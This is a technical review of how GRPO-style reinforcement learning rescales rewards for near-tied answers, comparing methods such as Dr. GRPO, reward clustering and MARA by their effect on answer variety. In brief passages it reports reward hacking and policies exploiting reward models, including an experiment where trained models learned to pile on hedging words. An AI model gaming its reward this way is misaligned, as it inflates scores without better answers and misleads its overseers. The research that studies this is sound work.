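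Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced this version in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as part of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which also stops dividing by the length of each response. They objected that, on math problems, dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to very easy and very hard questions, where nearly all answers get the same reward. They also noted that the standard deviation does not appear in a correct derivation of the gradient from the objective. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math the division raises these questions' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

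Among open-ended prompts, the corresponding shift is toward those whose answers are all about equally good. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.02, the near-tied half of the batch contributes 50% of the total squared advantage under per-group division and 0.04% under either of the other methods.

A developer can also keep the division but set a minimum for the divisor. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) does this for groups in which every attempt succeeds and only efficiency varies. The minimum is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards at a chosen success rate p. For example, a success rate of 90% gives a minimum of 0.3.

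The next table compares all four methods on a near-tie of 0.01, with groups of eight, β = 0.04 and the usual KL penalty. It assumes the batch has a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Divisor | Advantage of one response that leads seven tied ones | Final split between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 2.65 | almost 100% to 0% |
| Group's standard deviation, but at least 0.3 | 0.029 | 67% to 33% |
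| Standard deviation of the batch | 0.0175 | 61% to 39% |
| None | 0.00875 | 55% to 45% |

The choice often matters little on ordinary benchmarks. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral's reasoning models, compared group-level, minibatch-level and no normalization and found no significant difference in performance or response length growth. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that subtracting the group mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation gave higher accuracy than dividing by the group's. Both papers train reasoning models, and the rewards mostly record whether an answer is correct. The narrow range for such rewards would explain why the methods often perform alike, and also makes these comparisons a poor test of what happens to near-ties.

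Removing the division by the standard deviation also changes the balance between the rewards and the KL penalty, so a comparison at the same β can be misleading. *Plan-R1* (2025), on trajectory planning, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Dividing by it at least doubles the advantages, and developers have tuned β for these larger advantages. If they drop the division and change nothing else, the penalty can become strong enough to stop the policy from improving. *Plan-R1* therefore multiplies the centered rewards by a constant, as do Weng and colleagues, who use a factor of 6. This restores the overall strength of the rewards without giving near-tied groups extra weight.

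*Plan-R1* also removed the division for another reason. Its unsafe groups had a larger spread of rewards than its safe ones, so dividing by that spread made GRPO give less weight to the situations where the choice mattered most.

Mean-centering does not change the reward gap between nearly tied answers, so a small β can still make that gap decisive, as in the earlier example with four metaphors.

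## Experiments that flatten near-ties, and the case for finer scores

Several groups of researchers have changed the rewards themselves, not just how an algorithm rescales them. Some turned near-ties into exact ties. Others spread the scores further apart because they thought models learn too little from close scores. Most of these experiments measured accuracy or reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer). Only two measured how much a trained model's answers to the same prompt vary.

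### Merging scores that are close together

Viswanathan and colleagues use the dropout estimates of noise described earlier in a method called reward clustering. It goes through these steps for each group of responses:

1. Estimate the standard deviation of each response's score with dropout.
2. For each pair of responses, treat the scores as independent normal variables and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a limit Δ. If m is the gap between the two estimated scores and s is the square root of the sum of their variances, this probability is Φ((Δ − m)/s) − Φ((−Δ − m)/s).
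3. Join the most similar responses into clusters, and keep joining clusters as long as every pair inside a cluster has a probability above a threshold p*.
4. Replace each score with the rank of its cluster, so that responses in the lowest cluster get 1, those in the next get 2, and so on.

We can try this on Skywork V1's scores for the eight Wimbledon names, with Δ = 10 and p* = 0.8. If dropout gives every score a standard deviation of 0.3, the method forms two clusters. Djokovic, Halep, Strýcová and Hsieh get 2, while Cabal, Farah, Sock and Hingis get 1.

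The arbitrary 6.9-point gap between Djokovic and Hsieh disappears. But Cabal, who had scored 3.4 points above Sock, now ties with him. Half of the 16 equally good pairs tie, and the better answer wins in 8 of the 12 unequal pairs.

Clustering can also separate two scores whose difference is well within the limit. Suppose four responses score 0, 4, 8.5 and 12, with negligible noise. The method joins the first two and the last two, then stops because 0 and 12 are too far apart. The two middle responses get different ranks although they differ by only 4.5 points. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the two clusters get advantages of −1 and 1.

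Clustering raised specificity on the Ties prompts from RewardBench 2 for all four reward models the researchers tested. The table gives the changes in percentage points, except for the last column, which uses the benchmark's own scale.

| Reward model | Specificity | Discriminative ability | Average of the two | Benchmark's Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | +10.1 | −1.8 | +4.1 | −10.4 |
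| Skywork V2 | +5.2 | −2.1 | +1.5 | −14.7 |
| GRM | +37.1 | −14.4 | +11.4 | −22.6 |
| ArmoRM | +20.6 | −7.9 | +6.3 | −5.7 |

Flattening near-ties reduces some reward models' ability to separate unequal answers much more than others'. The share of unequal pairs that GRM separated fell from 97% to 83%, while Skywork V1's share fell only slightly. The benchmark's own score fell for every model, mostly because of its accuracy test, which a model fails on a prompt if even one correct answer ties with a wrong one. Skywork V1's pass rate on that test dropped from 99% of prompts to 75%.

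Making the scores coarser isn't enough by itself. Splitting each group at its median raised specificity to about 60%, but discriminative ability fell to about 67%, and the average of the two was lower than for the raw scores. Averaging four dropout scores without clustering didn't help either. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that taking more dropout samples did not improve the clusters, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of Δ.

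### Training on merged scores

Better specificity matters only if training would otherwise have learned the spurious differences. To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues planted one. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer prompts with checkable instructions and sorted the answers by whether they followed the instructions and whether they used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then built two kinds of comparison:

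- In most pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other didn't, and the two were equally confident or equally hedged.
- In the remaining pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and the label favored the hedged one.

The second kind made up 10% of one dataset and 20% of another. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then trained policies against it, with three runs per setting.

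When 20% of the pairs were spurious, policies trained on the raw scores learned to hedge heavily, and after improving early on, they got worse at following the instructions. When explaining why they thought the answer to a riddle was a casino, they eventually scattered "possibly" throughout. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept following the instructions. With 10% spurious pairs, policies trained on the raw scores also got worse, but they didn't obviously overuse hedges.

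This is good evidence that a preference between equally correct answers can spread through training and do damage. However, the preference was stronger than in most near-ties, because every label in the spurious pairs favored the same kind of answer. The experiment measured only instruction following and hedging, so we don't know whether clustering also kept the answers more varied.

The researchers then used four ordinary reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO. Half of the 60,000 prompts were math problems and checkable instructions, and half came from real chatbot conversations. Testing each reward model with two KL coefficients on three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and the researchers judged it significantly worse in none.

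Several of the largest gains from clustering scores came from avoiding failed runs. With ArmoRM and β = 0.05, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 47.2% before training, 20.8% after training with raw scores, and 45.1% after training with clustered scores. With Skywork V1, clustering improved accuracy by less than a percentage point.

One of the comparisons counted as not significantly worse was still a large drop. With Skywork V2 and β = 0.05, clustering lowered average MATH accuracy from 51.6% to 33.4%, because one of the three runs began answering the example questions in the prompt instead of the test question. The standard deviation across those runs was 28.3 points, so the 18-point drop was not significant. The 24 comparisons also come from only eight pairs of settings, each tested on three benchmarks.

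All three benchmarks measure accuracy or instruction following, so these runs don't directly measure variety. A policy trained with clustering could still end up giving mostly one answer, because exact ties don't stop the drift toward the likelier answer unless the whole group falls into one cluster.

### Equalizing the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues go further with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which corrects for the reference policy's preferences as well as the reward model's. It is a general form of the bonus that they gave the less likely number in the experiment with 1 and 2. MARA sets a threshold τ for a good answer and picks an anchor z, the good answer that the reference policy is most likely to give. Scores below τ stay the same. Every score of at least τ becomes

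r̄(y) = r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

In the formula for the best policy, this correction cancels π_ref(y), so every good answer gets the same probability, proportional to π_ref(z) · e^(r(z)/β).

In the earlier example of four metaphors for time, take β = 0.01 and suppose all four score above the threshold. The river is the anchor and keeps its score of 2.00. The corrected scores are 2.003 for the thief, 2.007 for the weaver and 2.014 for the glacier. The best policy gave the weaver 91% of the probability under the original scores, but gives each metaphor 25% under the corrected ones.

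MARA's corrections work only at the scale MARA calculates them for. In this example, if every answer in a group is good, the corrected rewards differ by a few hundredths at most. GRPO's division would enlarge those differences until training favored the rarest metaphor. GX-Chen and colleagues used MARA with an RLOO-style algorithm, which avoids the division.

MARA also equalizes the probabilities of individual responses rather than ideas. If one idea has a thousand acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first gets a hundred times as much probability in total. The correction can become large for long responses. When two good responses differ by 50 in log-probability, the less likely one gets a bonus of 2.5 at β = 0.05, whether its idea is unusual or its phrasing is awkward.

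The researchers also tested MARA on creative questions. They used a Skywork V2 reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot conversations, and set τ at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. They then counted distinct answers using *NoveltyBench*'s method. The errors below are bootstrap standard errors.

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different reward model | Distinct classes |
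|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

MARA did well on both quality and variety, but most of the differences in variety are small compared with the errors. With the usual penalty, MARA leads RLOO by 0.26 classes, with a standard error of about 0.34 if the errors are independent. With the reversed penalty, the lead is 0.74 classes, about two standard errors.

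Ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of classes, so MARA had little lost variety to restore. A second measure, based on embeddings, however, fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193 in all four trained models, and it was lowest for MARA with the usual penalty.

The researchers also used MARA to train models that propose drug molecules. On each of two tasks, it found about 4% more unique molecules above the lower of two score thresholds than the standard method did. The number of structurally distinct groups did not clearly rise, going from 67 to 59 on one task and from 35 to 36 on the other. We might expect this from a method that equalizes individual responses rather than groups of them.

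### Training without the division

In GX-Chen and colleagues' creative-question experiment, GRPO left the model with about as much variety as RLOO did. GRPO ended with 3.96 distinct classes and RLOO with 3.88, and the two were almost identical on the embedding measure. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, should have produced less variety than RLOO if that division enlarges arbitrary preferences.

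One possible reason is that Skywork scores often differ by several points, so the division may have shrunk the gaps instead of enlarging them. GRPO also raised the training reward less than RLOO (3.9 points compared with 4.6), so it may have moved less far from the starting model. A fairer test would compare the two at the same reward, using a reward model whose scores lie close together.

In May 2026, Weng and colleagues compared two versions of training on open-ended prompts. One divided the centered rewards by the group's standard deviation, and the other multiplied them by 6 instead. Their reward combined a judge's ratings on criteria written for each prompt, an overall rating, and the results of programs that check explicit requirements such as length.

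The two versions performed similarly at first. Later, the one without the division improved faster and peaked higher on both the training reward and a validation set of checkable instructions.

That fits the idea that enlarging near-ties wastes updates, but it was a single diagnostic run, and the researchers did not measure diversity. The constant could also have affected the result. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the version with the division made larger updates in any group with a smaller spread than that.

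*RankBuffer* (2026) found evidence for the opposite. It trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions with several algorithms, using a language model as the judge. GRPO scored 72.7 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, while Dr. GRPO, which drops the division, scored 56.2. GRPO also scored higher on the other three benchmarks.

Dr. GRPO also changes how training handles response length, so the division may not explain the whole difference. Dropping the division without multiplying by a constant can also make the KL penalty too strong relative to the rewards, as *Plan-R1* warned. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict Weng and colleagues, who did use a constant. Neither experiment shows which version keeps more of the equally good answers.

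### Accepting every valid answer

Li and colleagues flatten rewards by pooling the answers that different people gave. In one test, they used ProtoQA, a set of commonsense questions that each come with survey answers from about 100 people. The model lists ten answers to each question. In the ordinary setup, each survey respondent is a separate training example, so the model gets credit only for matching that person's answer. In the pooled setup, any answer that somebody gave earns a reward of 1, no matter how many people gave it.

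After 250 steps, the pooled reward scored 3.67 points higher than the ordinary setup (95% confidence interval 2.64 to 4.69) on the share of respondents whose answer appeared in the list. This measure gives popular answers more weight, although the pooled reward treated all valid answers alike. A finer reward, equal to the share of respondents who gave each answer, scored only 1.17 points higher than the ordinary setup, and the difference was not significant. The version with the finer reward also scaled advantages over the whole batch, so flat versus graded rewards was not the only difference being compared.

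Pooling also left fewer groups without any signal. All eight lists got the same reward in 81% of groups in the ordinary setup, but in 45% with the pooled reward. Pooling kept a valid answer from earning zero just because training happened to draw a person who had said something else.

Most of the advantage disappeared with longer training. After up to 500 steps, the pooled reward led by 0.96 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. This makes sense if the choice of respondent mainly adds noise. Different draws favor different answers, so the errors slow learning at first but largely cancel over time.

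Li and colleagues measured how many valid answers one list covered, but not how much the lists differ when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Their film, book and music experiments are slightly more relevant to variety. Between 92% and 95% of the valid items in the test data had been named by only one person, and the pooled reward recovered more of these rare items in every setting. Its gains were even larger for popular items, so it did not specifically favor unusual taste.

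### Ranking every answer

Another approach is to compare the answers directly and give each one a different reward. Pref-GRPO, the image-generation method designed to avoid "illusory advantages", compares every pair of images in a group. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

*RankBuffer* does something similar for text, with fewer comparisons. It keeps a list of earlier answers to each prompt, ordered from worst to best. A judge places each new answer between two answers on the list, then ranks any new answers that landed in the same place. With G answers in the group, the reward is

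r = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

where q is 0 for the worst answer and G − 1 for the best.

For a group of eight, the rewards run from −1 to 1 in equal steps. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are always 1.43, 1.02, 0.61 and 0.20 for the top half and the negatives of these for the bottom half. They are the same whether the group is eight equally good metaphors or eight answers that range from brilliant to useless.

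Win rates have the same problem. Comparing every pair of eight answers, with no draws, produces 28 wins, which can't be split equally among the eight. Even in the closest possible result, where four answers win four times and four win three times, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages of about 1 and −1.

How much harm this does depends on how the judge breaks ties. Suppose a group contains four river metaphors and four weaver metaphors, all equally good:

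- If the judge ranks them at random each time, the difference in average advantage between rivers and weavers is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Over 100 groups, the differences typically add up to about 7 in one direction or the other.
- If the judge always puts rivers first, the difference is 1.63 in every group. Over 100 groups, that adds up to 163.
- If each river beats each weaver 52% of the time, with fresh randomness in every group, the average difference is 0.065.

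A judge that prefers rivers 52 to 48 and always ranks them first favors them 25 times as strongly as a judge that picks them 52% of the time. When a judge slightly prefers one of two equally good answers, making it more consistent can make training less balanced.

Language-model judges have some of this randomness. For each of 100 prompts, Weng and colleagues had their judge score the same 16 responses ten times. The advantage of the same response changed sign 18.6% of the time without the programs that check explicit requirements, and 11.8% of the time with them.

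*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's inconsistency to detect ties. The judge compares two responses twice, with their order swapped the second time. If it picks a different response after the swap, the method counts the pair as a tie and leaves both responses out of the update.

This removes ties that the judge breaks by position, for example by always choosing the response it reads first. It removes only half of the ties that the judge breaks with two independent coin tosses, because the tosses agree half the time. It removes none of the ties that the judge always breaks in favor of rivers.

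Cao and colleagues trained models to play characters and measured diversity by using embeddings to count clusters of similar responses. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average was 3.28 clusters before training and 1.98 after GRPO. Their own method, which drops inconsistent comparisons, averaged 1.84 without a separate reward for diversity and 2.27 with one. Dropping inconsistent comparisons therefore didn't preserve variety by itself, at least in this experiment. The paper gives no error estimates for these averages, and cluster counts can depend heavily on the clustering method.

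*RankBuffer* has the better results on quality. Its method scored 82.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 74.2 for the best method that rated answers one at a time, and 67.3 on WritingBench, compared with 66.1. But the same language model judged the answers in training and in the tests. If that judge has arbitrary preferences, learning them would raise the test scores too. The paper's main comparisons cover quality and the resources needed for judging, not the variety of a model's answers to one prompt.

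### Why finer scores can help

Scores that are too close together can slow training. Razin and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this can happen even when a reward model ranks every pair correctly. If the rewards barely vary under the current policy, the objective is nearly flat, and each update changes little.

The simple softmax model used earlier shows why. The slope for answer i is p_i(r_i − J), where J is the average reward. The absolute values of the slopes add up to the average distance between a reward and J, which can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.01, this sum is at most 0.01.

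GRPO's division makes up for a small spread in scores, so the argument applies mainly to algorithms that don't divide this way. But even with GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all the same, and clustering creates more such groups. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could lower a model's peak ability by slowing its learning.

Differences among the best answers also matter more than differences among poor ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that policies exploit reward models largely because those models can't reliably tell excellent answers from very good ones. The formula for the best policy supports this, because when β is small, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers. A mistake in ordering the top answers can then decide what the model says, while a mistake in ordering the two worst has almost no effect. A method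 that merges the top scores, or treats everything above a threshold alike, keeps the policy from learning that one metaphor is better than the rest.

Coarse scores can also stop guiding training once every answer gets full marks, because there is no higher score to reach. To handle a related problem, Weng and colleagues gradually remove the judge's overall rating during the first 800 steps, because by then the responses to a prompt have become similar in overall quality. They keep the ratings on specific criteria and favor criteria that can still separate broadly acceptable answers.

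*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines fine and coarse scores to train agents that search the web and write reports. For questions with checkable requirements, it gives partial credit for each requirement met, because a single right-or-wrong reward doesn't show which part of a long answer succeeded. For open-ended reports, a judge compares the agent's report with a reference report and gives a continuous score. *QUEST* then converts that score into a few ordered levels, with one cutoff where the two reports are equally good.

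Viswanathan and colleagues reply to the argument about variance that its source matters more than its size. We can split the variance of the scores in two:

total variance = variance between quality levels + average variance within a level

Suppose half the answers are good and half are poor, with average scores of 1 and 0, and scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance between the halves is then 0.25, and the variance within each is 0.09. Perfect clustering would remove the variance within each half and keep the variance between them, so training could still learn to prefer good answers. If all the answers are good, the only variance is the 0.09 among them, and training on it would teach arbitrary preferences.

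The same split applies to the argument about excellent answers. If readers can tell an excellent metaphor from a very good one, the two belong to different levels, and a reward model should score the excellent one higher. But in practice, clustering has to be done without access to the true levels. With GRM, it merged many equally good answers but also lost about one in seven of the distinctions between better and worse ones.

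More detailed criteria can improve both sides of this trade-off. When Weng and colleagues used Qwen3.5-35B to give each answer one overall rating, it scored 88.6 on the Ties section of RewardBench 2. Adding ratings on criteria written for each prompt raised the score to 97.3. Each criterion gets a yes, a partial yes or a no, so two correct answers that meet the same criteria get the same criteria ratings, however differently they are worded. With the criteria ratings alone, the Ties score was 91.8 when GPT-5 wrote the criteria and 80.9 when an open model did, so the quality of the criteria matters.

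Weng and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with their combined reward and with an ordinary Skywork V2 reward model. The model averaged 49.9 across three benchmarks of instruction following and writing quality with the combined reward, and 44.2 with Skywork V2. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model also kept a wider range of good answers.
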